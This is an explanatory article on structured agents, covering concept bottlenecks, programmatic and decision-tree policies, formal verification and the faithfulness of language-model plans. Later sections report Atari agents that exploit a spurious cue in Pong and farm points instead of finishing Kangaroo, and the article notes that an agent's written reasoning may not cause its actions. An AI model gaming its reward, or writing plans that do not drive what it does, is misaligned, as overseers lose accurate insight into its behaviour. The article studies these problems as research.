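# Structure built into an agent and structure the agent writes for itself

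## What it means for structure to be enforced or self-generated

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take a sequence of actions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state or, if the description is partial, the observation), picks an action, and gets back a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each possible action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which often turns raw pixels into an action with no intermediate step that a person can easily interpret.

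Researchers have long tried to improve on this by giving the agent knowledge of the task in advance. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) calls such knowledge side information, and much of it concerns how a task divides into parts. For example, the designers of a tutoring system that picks exercises for a student could tell it that the subject has distinct areas of knowledge with relations among them, rather than let it treat the student's situation as one undivided block of data. A structured prior is an assumption of this kind that designers build into a learning agent. The paper lists four benefits that researchers hope for: learning from less data, generalisation to new situations, interpretability and safety.

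Structure is enforced when the agent's computation allows it to choose an action only through that structure. This is true of a policy written as a short program or a decision tree, and of a network with a concept bottleneck, a layer that reduces the input to named concepts before the decision. Some structured priors don't constrain the finished agent in this way. For example, designers may use what they know to add extra reward during training and still end up with an opaque network.

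Language-model agents get their structure in another way. A language model is a neural network that continues a text prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop with some tools, and the implementation is often little more than that, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software puts the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The software executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message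 instead of another call.

Self-generated structure is a plan, checklist, tool call or line of reasoning that a language model writes as text and that its later output may or may not follow. In Codex, for example, the model can write a plan by calling the tool `update_plan`, whose only required argument is the plan. The call adds the plan to the conversation history, alongside the original request and earlier calls and their results, such as file contents and error messages. Each later prompt includes this history, until it grows too long and the software replaces it with a condensed version. The loop that Bolin describes has no step at which software compares the next command with the plan. Developers sometimes write the plan into the prompt themselves, and *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such plans as "advisory" too.

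### The two formulas

The enforced case looks like this:

action = f(g(observation))

The function g reduces the observation to an intermediate structure, such as a list of objects with their distances, and f takes only that structure as input and outputs an action. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used the formula for image models. In its medical example, g maps a knee x-ray to clinical findings such as bone spurs, and f maps the findings to a grade of arthritis, so the prediction relies on the x-ray "entirely through the bottleneck". When the policy is a program, f is the program, and g may simply read off a few variables.

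For a language-model agent the formula is different:

action ~ p(action | input, written structure)

The tilde means that the system draws the action from a probability distribution, which depends on everything to the right of the bar, including both the written structure and the input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for robot policies that produce reasoning before they move. With o for the observation, z for the reasoning and a for the action, such a policy is π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) π(z | o). The paper contrasts this with an ideal chain in which the last term, for the action, is p(a | z), without o. In that term, z stands for the final step of the reasoning.

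Training could lead a language model to behave as though o were absent from that term. The formula allows this but doesn't require it, so we have to measure whether a given model does it on a given task. With f(g(observation)), an engineer can settle the question by looking at how the components are connected.

Enforced and self-generated structure differ even when the model's output is not random. Developers can switch sampling off and always take the most probable output, which makes the action a fixed, repeatable function h(input, written structure). The input can still affect the action directly, without going through the written structure. Randomness is still a fair concern, and *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the difference down to it. An "if" branch in a program runs exactly when its condition holds, whereas a model that chooses the next step is sampling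 it, and small error rates compound over a long task.

Real systems mix the two cases. Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which predefined code sets the order of the steps and calls a model within them. A workflow enforces the order of the steps but not their content. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular link in the computation is enforced than whether a whole agent is.

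### A braking rule at 8 metres

Suppose a vehicle has to brake whenever an obstacle is closer than 10 metres. In the enforced version, g estimates the distance from a camera image and f is one line of code: if the distance is under 10, brake, otherwise hold speed. An obstacle stands 8 metres away and g returns 8. The vehicle must brake. The image may also show a green light, and the vehicle may have held its speed in fifty similar-looking scenes, but neither fact reaches f. (If g misjudges the scene and returns 12, the vehicle will hold its speed just as dependably.)

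Now suppose a language model is in charge and writes the same rule early in the run: brake when the distance is under 10 metres. Later the loop delivers a reading of 8 metres. By then the context also contains a message from a passenger who is late for a train, and a log of earlier steps at which the vehicle held its speed at 9 metres and nothing went wrong. The loop requires only that the model produce some output. The rule will probably make braking much more likely, say 99 percent, but the loop continues normally if the model doesn't brake. If the draws are independent, the chance that it brakes at all of 100 such readings is about 37 percent. The passenger's message can also change the 99 percent.

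Structure can also be both self-generated and enforced. The model writes the rule once, and an executor, meaning ordinary software that carries out a plan or program step by step, applies it to every reading. If the brakes can be controlled only through the executor, the vehicle must brake at 8 metres whatever else the context contains.

### Why agreement is not enough

If the language model brakes at 8 metres, its action matches the rule it wrote, but this does not show that the rule caused the action. The model may have learned from its training that vehicles brake for nearby obstacles, and this could explain both the rule and the braking.

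In the study of causes, a mediator is an intermediate step through which an input affects a decision. A bypass is any influence, intended or not, that affects the decision without going through the stated mediator. The passenger's message is a bypass if it changes the braking while the written rule stays the same.

Koh and colleagues compare several ways to connect an input, a set of concepts and an output. In a chain from input to concepts to output, an edit to the concepts carries through to the output. In a fork, where a network predicts the concepts and the output separately from the same input, an edit to the concepts does not change the output, however well the predictions agree. In a system where the final stage receives both the concepts and the original input, edits have some effect, but the side channel from the input prevents anyone from changing one concept in isolation. A language-model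 agent has such a side channel, and its behaviour could resemble any of these arrangements.

To find out which, an experimenter needs to edit the mediator, hold the input fixed and observe whether the decision changes. In the braking example, the experimenter replaces "10 metres" with "5 metres" in the model's notes and leaves the 8-metre reading and the rest of the context alone. If the rule determines the action, the vehicle now holds its speed. If it still brakes, something else is causing the action. The edit has to change what the rule requires. Had the experimenter changed 10 to 9, the rule would still call for braking at 8 metres, and braking would reveal nothing. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using tasks in which a fixed calculation leads from the structure to the decision, such as adding up the items of a grading rubric, so that each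 edit implies one correct new answer. Braking despite a 5-metre rule may be good driving, but it still fails the test, which checks only whether the rule caused the action.

A successful edit doesn't rule out a bypass, because the action might respond to both the rule and the passenger. Testing for a bypass takes a second experiment that varies the message while keeping the rule and the reading fixed. Causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl set out in 2001, distinguishes the indirect effect, which the first experiment tests, from the direct effect, which the second tests. The indirect effect is the change in the decision when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value that a different input would have given it. The direct effect is the change in the decision when the input changes but the mediator stays the same. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this analysis to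 language models, with the problem as the input and the model's reasoning steps as the mediator. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies it to hints that experimenters add to a question. The direct effect of a hint is its influence on the answer when the chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, is held fixed. In f(g(observation)), the direct effect is always zero because f receives only the output of g.

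Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated structure causes the decision rather than just accompanying it. It differs from usefulness because reasoning that improves performance, which Foutter and colleagues call functional, can still misrepresent how the policy arrived at its action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, add that written reasoning may carry out computation that the next action needs, leave useful notes for later decisions, or merely describe a decision it did not cause. They argue that researchers have to intervene on when the model reasons, what stays in the prompt and what the text states to tell these roles apart.

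Foutter and colleagues give a short proof that if the reasoning causes the action step by step, a perfect judge would find each step consistent with the next. The converse fails, because consistent reasoning can accompany an action that the policy computed another way. The proof also assumes that a step that causes the next also gives a reason for it. A robot that turned right whenever it wrote "left" would break this assumption, because its reasoning would both cause its action and contradict it. A match between plan and action is therefore some evidence that the two are linked, but a mismatch is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the link, though it does not identify the fault.

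### Five claims about structure

When people call a structured agent safer or easier to understand, they may be making any of five claims. Some of these can be true of an agent without the others.

1. Complete path: the action depends on the input only through the structure. Whenever g reduces two observations to the same structure, the agent treats them alike. An obstacle at 8 metres in the rain and an obstacle at 8 metres in sunshine lead to the same action if distance is all that g passes on.

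2. Editing: changing the structure changes the action as its meaning implies. A user of a concept bottleneck can replace the predicted concepts c with a corrected set c̃, and the model then outputs f(c̃), in the notation of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). It is not enough that the action changes somehow. Raising the braking threshold from 10 metres to 15 has to produce braking at 12 metres and make no difference at 20.

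3. Removal: what somebody removes from the structure cannot influence the action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rely on this when they take the opponent's position out of the distances available to an agent that plays the video game Pong, so that it has to attend to the ball. The claim covers information as well as labels. If a part that remains carries the same information under another name, the removal is incomplete. In a language-model agent, deleting a line from the plan leaves whatever prompted that line in the context.

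4. Proof: a property holds for every input in a stated set. The precise statement of the property is the specification. For the braking program it might read: for every distance from 0 up to but not including 10 metres, the output is "brake". Anyone can confirm this from the single line of code, and longer programs call for software that checks the proof. A thousand successful test drives would be evidence of a different sort, since they cover a thousand cases. The stated set matters a good deal. A proof about distances has no bearing on whether the camera estimates them correctly.

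5. Meaning: the parts mean what their labels say. Koh and colleagues estimate this by comparing a model's predicted concepts with human annotations on data that they kept out of training. They note the usual caveat that a skewed set of test data can give high marks to a model that has learned a spurious correlation.

The fifth claim is the easiest to overlook, because the formula f(g(observation)) doesn't cover it. Suppose the number labelled "distance" in the braking program actually tracks the brightness of the image. The action is still computed from that number alone, editing the number still changes the braking, and the proof about values under 10 still holds, but the vehicle brakes when the image is dark.

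## Policies written as programs and decision trees

A programmatic policy is a short program or decision tree that a computer runs to choose each action. It is the clearest example of enforced structure.

The hard part is finding a good program. Deep reinforcement learning improves a neural network by gradient descent, which shifts each of the network's numbers slightly in the direction that raises the reward. This works because a slight shift in a number usually causes a slight change in behaviour. Programs rarely change so smoothly. Adding an "if" or swapping one sensor for another can turn a car that finishes the race into one that hits a wall, with no gradient between the two for the search to follow. Several methods from 2018 and 2019 therefore use a neural network to help find the program.

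### A racing program copied from a network

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Each program takes readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

The policies are programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task. It has numbers, arithmetic, if-then-else and two operations on past sensor readings. `peek` fetches a single reading, and `fold` combines several, for instance by adding them up. A "sketch" narrows the language to programs of a certain form. For TORCS, the sketch allows only programs that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in control engineering. A PID controller calculates the error between a reading and a target, and outputs a weighted sum of the current error, the total of recent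 errors, and the change since the last reading. The sketch leaves the weights and the switching conditions open.

The search produced a short acceleration program that uses only two of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise. Both branches use the same three weights (3.97, 0.01 and 48.79).

The search algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), starts by training a neural network in the usual way. This network, the "oracle", drives a lap while the algorithm records the sensor readings and the oracle's actions. NDPS then looks for the program whose outputs on those readings are closest to the oracle's. In each round, it lists programs similar in structure to the current one, giving priority to shorter ones. It then tunes the numbers in these programs and keeps the best match.

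The program also has to drive its own laps, because it makes mistakes that the oracle never makes, such as steering towards a wall, and recordings of the oracle's driving don't show what to do then. After each lap, the oracle supplies the action it would have taken at every point the program reached, and NDPS adds these examples to its collection. The search ends when the reward stops improving. When Verma and colleagues left out either these extra laps or the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

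The program was slower than the network, averaging 61.6 seconds a lap against 54.3 on the easier of two tracks and 158.9 against 109.7 on the harder one. It steered more smoothly, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.60 on the easier track. It also coped better with sensor faults. When readings from the two sensors that the program depends on had a 50 percent chance of being blocked, it covered 1,976 metres of the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. On four tracks that neither had trained on, the program finished every race and the network crashed in every one.

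### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

A decision tree is a program made entirely of nested yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball's horizontal position below 12?", with an action at the end of each path. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose trees because existing software can check them efficiently. Their algorithm, VIPER, also copies an oracle. It needs to know what the oracle would do in each state and how much future reward each possible action would bring, an estimate that many reinforcement-learning methods produce anyway. VIPER works as follows:

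1. The oracle plays several games, and VIPER records each state along with the oracle's action.
2. VIPER gives each state a weight equal to V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the future reward that the oracle expects from state s, and min Q(s, a) is the future reward after the worst available action. The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.
3. It draws a training set from the recorded states, picking heavily weighted states more often, and fits a decision tree to it.
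4. The new tree plays the next games. The oracle supplies its own action for every state that the tree reaches, VIPER adds these to the record, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

Without step 2, this is essentially DAgger, an older method that treats all disagreements with the oracle as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues give an example of how that can go wrong. One policy agrees with the oracle in every state except the one where it must turn to reach the reward, so it earns nothing. Another policy disagrees almost everywhere but still earns nearly the maximum.

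The weighting concentrates a small tree's few tests on the states that matter. In the Atari version of Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes, counting both tests and actions, for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

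### Letting the network and the program improve each other

NDPS and VIPER both copy a network that has finished training. If the network crashes, the copy tends to crash too, and the network never adapts to what a program can express. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses these problems with PROPEL, which alternates between two steps.

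PROPEL begins with a program π. In the gradient step, it holds π fixed and trains a network f that adds a correction to the program's output, so that the combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number. Ordinary gradient descent works here because only the network changes. In the projection step, PROPEL uses the methods of NDPS or VIPER to search for the program that best imitates h. This step is named after projection in geometry because it replaces h, which lies outside the set of permitted programs, with a nearby policy inside it. The new program replaces π and the cycle repeats. The final policy is a program with no network.

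Verma and colleagues ran each method 25 times on five TORCS tracks. On the two longest, the neural network crashed in 68 and 92 percent of runs, and NDPS, which copied it, crashed just as often. PROPEL's programs crashed in 16 percent of runs on both. This was partly because PROPEL started from a hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed. When it started from a trained network instead, it too failed on several tracks.

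They also tested each policy on the tracks it had not trained on, which gives 20 pairs of training and test tracks. PROPEL's programs typically completed a lap in 10 of the 20 pairs, and the network did so in 2. The network was faster in both.

The programs in these experiments differed from the networks in other ways too, which may explain why they generalised better. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined the experiments of four papers that had reported this advantage and found that neural policies could generalise just as well after simple changes to their training. The changes included using a simpler network, giving it the same few inputs as the program, and rewarding caution, since agents that drive slowly generalise better. The NDPS racing program fits this explanation because it ignored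 27 of its 29 sensors and drove slowly.

So restricting what a policy responds to seems to help on new tracks, but a network can be restricted in the same way. Despite their findings, Rajabpour and colleagues think that the usual benchmarks understate the advantages of programs. They want tests that require algorithmic devices such as a stack (a memory that returns the most recent item first), which a program can express easily but which may be hard for a network to learn.

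### How long the best program has to be

The racing programs and VIPER's trees have no loops, and they remember at most a few recent readings. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) searches for programs in a richer language, with while-loops, to steer a simulated robot called Karel around a grid. It uses simple hill climbing, which makes random changes to parts of a program and moves to a changed version if it earns more reward. This method matched or beat systems that first train a neural network to arrange programs in a continuous space and then search there.

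Whatever the search method, a policy language may exclude the best policy or express it only as an enormous program. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, settled whether this happens for one family of gridworlds. Each gridworld is a flat square divided into polygons, and each polygon permits movement only in certain directions. The agent has to reach a target polygon in as few moves as possible, and nothing is random.

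Giving each polygon one direction isn't always enough. In one of their examples, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, going right the first time and left the second. They therefore use a language of loops, each of which tells the agent to follow a set of rules until it reaches a particular edge. Each rule specifies the stretch of edge to aim for next and which end of it to prefer.

Shabadi and colleagues prove that, whenever the target is reachable, this language contains an optimal program whose size is at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of polygons. With n polygons there are at most n² edges, the program needs at most one loop per edge, and the m-th loop has at most 12m instructions. The total is therefore at most 6n²(n² + 1) instructions, or 3,900 for five polygons. The program can be much shorter than this bound. One of their examples, a spiral of five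 polygons, needs a single loop with rules for four starting edges.

The theorem guarantees that a good program exists, but not that it behaves safely. Shabadi and colleagues leave methods for verifying these programs, and the question of whether they generalise, to future work.

### A proof in three cases

The main safety argument for programmatic policies is that people can prove things about them. A small example shows how. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle, and once a second its controller reads the distance and applies one of three rules:

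- At 20 metres or more, drive at 10 metres per second.
- At 10 metres or more but under 20, drive at 5 metres per second.
- Under 10 metres, stop.

In the model of the environment, the vehicle does exactly what the controller commands, so its new distance from the obstacle equals the old distance minus the distance driven. Under the specification, a vehicle that starts at least 5 metres from the obstacle must never get closer than 5 metres.

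There are infinitely many possible distances, but only three cases to check. In the first branch, the vehicle starts from at least 20 metres and drives 10, which leaves at least 10. In the second, it starts from at least 10 and drives 5, which leaves at least 5. In the third, it starts from at least 5 and doesn't move, so the distance stays the same. Every distance of at least 5 metres falls into one of these branches, and each branch leaves at least 5 metres. The vehicle is therefore safe after one second and, by the same argument, after every later second.

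The proof only has to cover the shortest distance in each branch, because the controller treats all distances in a branch alike and the longer ones leave more room.

Suppose the designer had set the lower threshold at 8 metres instead of 10. At a reading of exactly 8, the vehicle would drive 5 metres and end up 3 metres from the obstacle. For larger programs, researchers find such cases with a solver, which is software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They use it to search for a state that is consistent with the program and the environment model but breaks the specification. Any such state is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. The method would work just as well if a language model had written the three rules.

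Many neural networks also divide their inputs into finitely many regions and apply a simple linear rule in each. In principle, the same kind of proof applies to them, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts some network controllers into exactly equivalent trees. But a network can have a vast number of regions, and a solver may need T copies of the whole network to check its behaviour over T steps, which can make the problem intractable. The racing network that Verma and colleagues used had three layers of 600 units, and they knew of no verifier that could handle it in a reasonable time.

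No algorithm can verify the safety of every agent written as an unbounded program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that an algorithm can decide whether an agent is safe if three finite limits apply to the agent, but not if any of them is missing. One proof uses an agent that makes a harmful request only if another program eventually stops running, and no algorithm can predict that for every program. Real systems are finite, so an algorithm can always decide whether they are safe, but the check may take far too long.

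### What researchers have proved about learned controllers

The table lists the main properties that researchers checked for NDPS and VIPER. Some are much more informative about safety than others.

| Controller | Property | Model of the environment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS program, TORCS | Nearly constant engine speed means no large jump in acceleration | None | Proved |
| NDPS programs, TORCS | Steering and acceleration stay within fixed bounds | None, only limits on the sensor readings | Proved, but the simulator already imposes its own limits |
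| VIPER tree, 31 nodes, toy Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | Exact rules of a simplified game | Counterexample, then proof after repair |
| VIPER tree, 3 nodes, cart-pole | The pole stays near upright for 10 steps | Linear approximation | Proved |
| VIPER tree, 3 nodes, cart-pole | The system settles at its balance point from nearby states | Polynomial approximation of degree 5 | Proved for a tree copied from a different oracle |
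| VIPER tree, 769 nodes, Atari Pong | Small changes to the state leave the action the same | None | Safe margins computed at five states |

A reader can check the property in the first row by hand. Under this property, if the last few changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The term for recent change contributes at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. If the car crosses the 0.001 line, the target moves by 0.04, which contributes 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.16. The remaining terms add less than 0.03, for a total of about 0.48. This proves a limit on how the program responds to its inputs, but not that the car stays on the track, which depends on how the car moves. PROPEL's verified property is also about smoothness, and a solver confirmed it in half a second.

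The toy Pong proof goes further because it covers the game as well as the policy. Bastani and colleagues replaced the opponent with a wall and assumed that the ball has a minimum vertical speed. They then only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The extracted tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball.

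Bastani and colleagues found two repairs for this counterexample. They could add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the troublesome region, or make the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game instead of the policy. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The original network did not fail from this starting position, so the copying introduced the fault. But they could not rule out other faults in the network, as they could for the repaired tree.

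In cart-pole, a moving cart has to balance a pole, and a controller earns a full score as long as the pole doesn't fall, even if it never settles. Good scores concealed a problem here too. Neither the first tree nor the network it was extracted from was stable in the technical sense of returning to balance. Bastani and colleagues had to extract a new tree from a different kind of oracle, taken from control theory and designed to be stable. They could then prove that the new tree was stable in a small region around the balance point.

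Without a model of Atari Pong's dynamics, researchers couldn't prove that a decision tree policy wins the game or even returns the ball. They could only measure how far the state could shift before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds per state. For a comparable network, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Trees are much easier to check, but the most meaningful proofs so far concern very simple environments.

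### What a proof leaves out

The proof about the three-branch controller is correct, but it covers only the three rules, under the stated model and for the stated specification. Because of each of these limits, the vehicle could still hit something.

Neither the braking rule nor the learned controllers above are protected against errors in perception. Under the braking rule, if the obstacle is 8 metres away but the sensor reports 10.5, the vehicle drives 5 metres and stops only 3 metres short. The learned controllers all receive symbolic inputs such as positions and speeds, which the proofs assume are correct. For the Atari Pong tree, software extracted these values from the screen. Bastani and colleagues consider symbolic inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, partly because most verification needs a symbolic model of the environment anyway.

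A proof can allow for sensor error. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 1 metre, the same three cases show that the vehicle always stays at least 4 metres away. Someone still has to establish the 1-metre figure by testing the sensor, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those tests.

The model may also be wrong. On a wet road, the vehicle might slide 2 metres further than the controller commanded, so if it started at 10 metres it would end at 3. The cart-pole proofs have this weakness because their approximations of the physics are accurate only near the balance point. One of the proofs also covers only ten time steps.

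Even writing the model down correctly takes care. In a report published by NIPS (2018), a referee for the VIPER paper questioned the formula for the ball's motion in toy Pong. As printed, the formula joins its conditions with "or" where it needs "and", so practically any motion satisfies it. That version would have let the ball jump anywhere, and the solver could never have completed the proof, so the software presumably used the right one. A formula that excluded motions the ball can make would be more dangerous, because a faulty controller could pass verification.

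Finally, the specification may omit something important. A vehicle that never moves satisfies the 5-metre rule. The rule also doesn't cover a cyclist beside the vehicle, and rewriting the specification alone couldn't fix this, because the controller and its model have only one variable, the distance ahead. The designers of a policy language decide what its programs can respond to, which also limits what can be proved about those programs.

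### How much of a program people can read

Researchers often describe programmatic policies as readable, which is obviously true of the smallest ones. Verma and colleagues call their racing programs human-readable "by construction" and consider interpretability hard to demonstrate by experiment. Others use the narrower idea of simulatability, which means that a person given the policy and a state can work out the action.

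VIPER's trees quickly become hard to read as they grow. The cart-pole tree has 3 nodes (one test and two possible actions). The toy Pong tree has 31 nodes, or 15 tests, and would fit on a page. The Atari Pong tree has 384 tests. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes, or 4,878 tests, and still scored slightly below the network it copied.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees are explainable, because one can always list the tests that led to an action, but that deep trees aren't simulatable, because people can't do the computation themselves. The second claim may be too strong for single decisions. If the Atari Pong tree were evenly balanced, each decision would take about nine tests, which a patient reader could follow. Predicting how the agent will play a whole game from the tree's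 384 tests, or noticing that one branch is dangerous, is much harder. A solver can easily check a tree of this size, so a policy can be verified even when it is far too big for people to read.

Researchers have not agreed on how large a policy can get before people can no longer read it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, a 2025 paper that compares many kinds of small program, notes that the field has no clear definition of interpretability, so any claim depends on the definition chosen. It uses measurable proxies for simulatability instead of human subjects. No type of policy gave the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task, and more interpretable policies sometimes performed better. These proxies can rank policies, but they don't show at what point a person can no longer follow one.

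Researchers need to test people to find out whether a readable policy helps them predict what an agent will do. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which participants see selected states from Atari games together with the agent's interpretable policy and have to infer its next action. This directly tests simulatability for single decisions. Predicting how an agent will behave over a whole game is harder and matters more to somebody deciding whether to deploy it.

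Readability is most useful when it lets people fix a policy. In *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018) hand-edited a decision tree that performed poorly on the cart-pole task. One edit made the cart move in the direction the pole was leaning, which raised the average score from 9 to 104. Further edits brought it to 200, the maximum. This is a small demonstration on an easy task, but it shows that editing a tree can change the policy's behaviour in the way a reader would expect.

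They then trained neural networks to imitate the edited trees. The network that copied the best tree scored 185, and the one that copied the 104-point tree scored 66, so the copies had lost part of the repair. Saulières classes NDPS, VIPER and PROPEL as methods that build a readable surrogate for an opaque policy. Edits to the surrogate and proofs about it apply to the agent itself if the surrogate replaces the network and chooses the actions. If the network stays in control, the surrogate only documents it and may be wrong in exactly the states that matter.

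## Object-centric agents in Pong and other Atari games

The decision trees in the last section took numbers such as the positions of the ball and the paddle as input. A neural network that plays an Atari game from the screen usually receives four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. An object-centric agent reduces the screen to a list of objects and uses that list to choose its action.

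### From a screen to an action

The basic design is the concept bottleneck, in which g reduces the input to named concepts and f computes the output from those concepts. Designers choose the concepts in advance and can train g on examples people have labelled with them. In most image models, each concept describes a property of a single object, such as its colour or position.

Games need more than this. Whether a paddle should move up depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle, and on where the ball is going. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a second bottleneck for relations between objects. Their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), choose an action in three stages:

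1. Objects: an extractor lists the objects in the most recent frames with their properties, which include category, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Relations: a fixed set of functions computes quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. Training doesn't alter these functions, but a person can add or delete some.
3. Action: a selector picks the action from the relations. Designers can also let some of the objects' own properties through to it.

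The selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. After training, VIPER copies this network into a decision tree, which replaces it as the policy. In Skiing, one branch steers right when the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

Each stage receives only what the previous one passes on, so people can restrict the agent by "pruning" concepts. They can delete an object, a property, a type of relation, or a relation between two particular objects. They can also delete redundant actions and use the concepts to define extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues call an agent "guided" if a person has intervened in these ways.

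The SCoBots paper compares guided SCoBots with ordinary pixel-based networks on nine Atari games, training both with the same standard learning algorithm, PPO. It reports that SCoBots performed at least as well in every game, and the scores mostly support this. SCoBots averaged 5,043 in Asterix and 4,050 in Kangaroo, compared with 2,127 and 790 for the pixel-based networks. In Boxing, SCoBots averaged only 69 to the networks' 90, though both far exceeded the human reference score of 4.

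However, they trained for only 20 million frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) trained a pixel-based PPO network for 200 million frames, and the network scored 8,588 in Asterix and 13,525 in Kangaroo. The SCoBots results are good evidence that an agent can learn quickly through bottlenecks, but weaker evidence that it ends up as skilled as a network without them.

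### The agent that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the other player misses. An unguided SCoBot won by 17 points on average. But when Delfosse and colleagues examined its decision tree, they found that the agent largely ignored the ball and chose its actions based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's.

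This works because the game moves the enemy paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights every 10 frames during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6 percent. They suggest that the enemy paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

This reading of the tree was tested in a version of Pong where the enemy is invisible but still plays. The ball and the agent's own paddle look unchanged, so an agent that tracks the ball should cope. SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and so did the deep agents, which play from pixels and have no tree to read.

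Nobody had noticed this problem in the deep agents, and importance maps, the usual way of explaining them, did little to reveal it. An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For Pong, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which one would expect whether the agent was aiming the ball past the enemy paddle or copying that paddle's movements. The maps show that the enemy paddle matters but not how the network uses it, whereas the relation and the threshold can be read directly from the tree.

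When an object is hidden, a network might fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar. A second version of the game mostly avoids this problem by keeping the enemy visible but making it stand still after returning the ball, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is. There, the PPO network that Blüml and colleagues trained went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Random play loses by about 21.

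Delfosse and colleagues fixed their agent by removing the enemy from its set of objects. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the enemy was hidden. It had learned to return the ball at angles that are hard for the enemy to reach, which doesn't require knowing where the enemy is.

The structure made the shortcut readable and allowed it to be removed permanently, but it didn't prevent the agent from learning it. Agents with and without the shortcut scored almost the same in the ordinary game, so the training reward gave no reason to avoid it. Once the enemy is off the list, the selector receives no input describing it, so further training can't bring the shortcut back.

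A developer might also be able to fix a pixel-based network by training it with the enemy hidden, but they would first have to suspect that the enemy was the problem. In this case, the suspicion came from reading a tree.

### When the reward is at fault

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong problem as goal misalignment, meaning that the agent optimised a side-goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. One could also say the agent had the right goal, returning the ball, but used the wrong cue. In Kangaroo, the goal itself was wrong. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. But punching monkeys earns more points in total than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Unguided SCoBots got good scores this way without completing the level.

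Pruning could not easily fix this, because deleting the monkeys from the list would make the intended task of climbing past them harder. Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward instead. At each step, the agent received extra reward for moving towards the correct end of its current floor (left on some floors, right on others) and a smaller amount for moving up. Guided SCoBots then completed the level in every evaluation.

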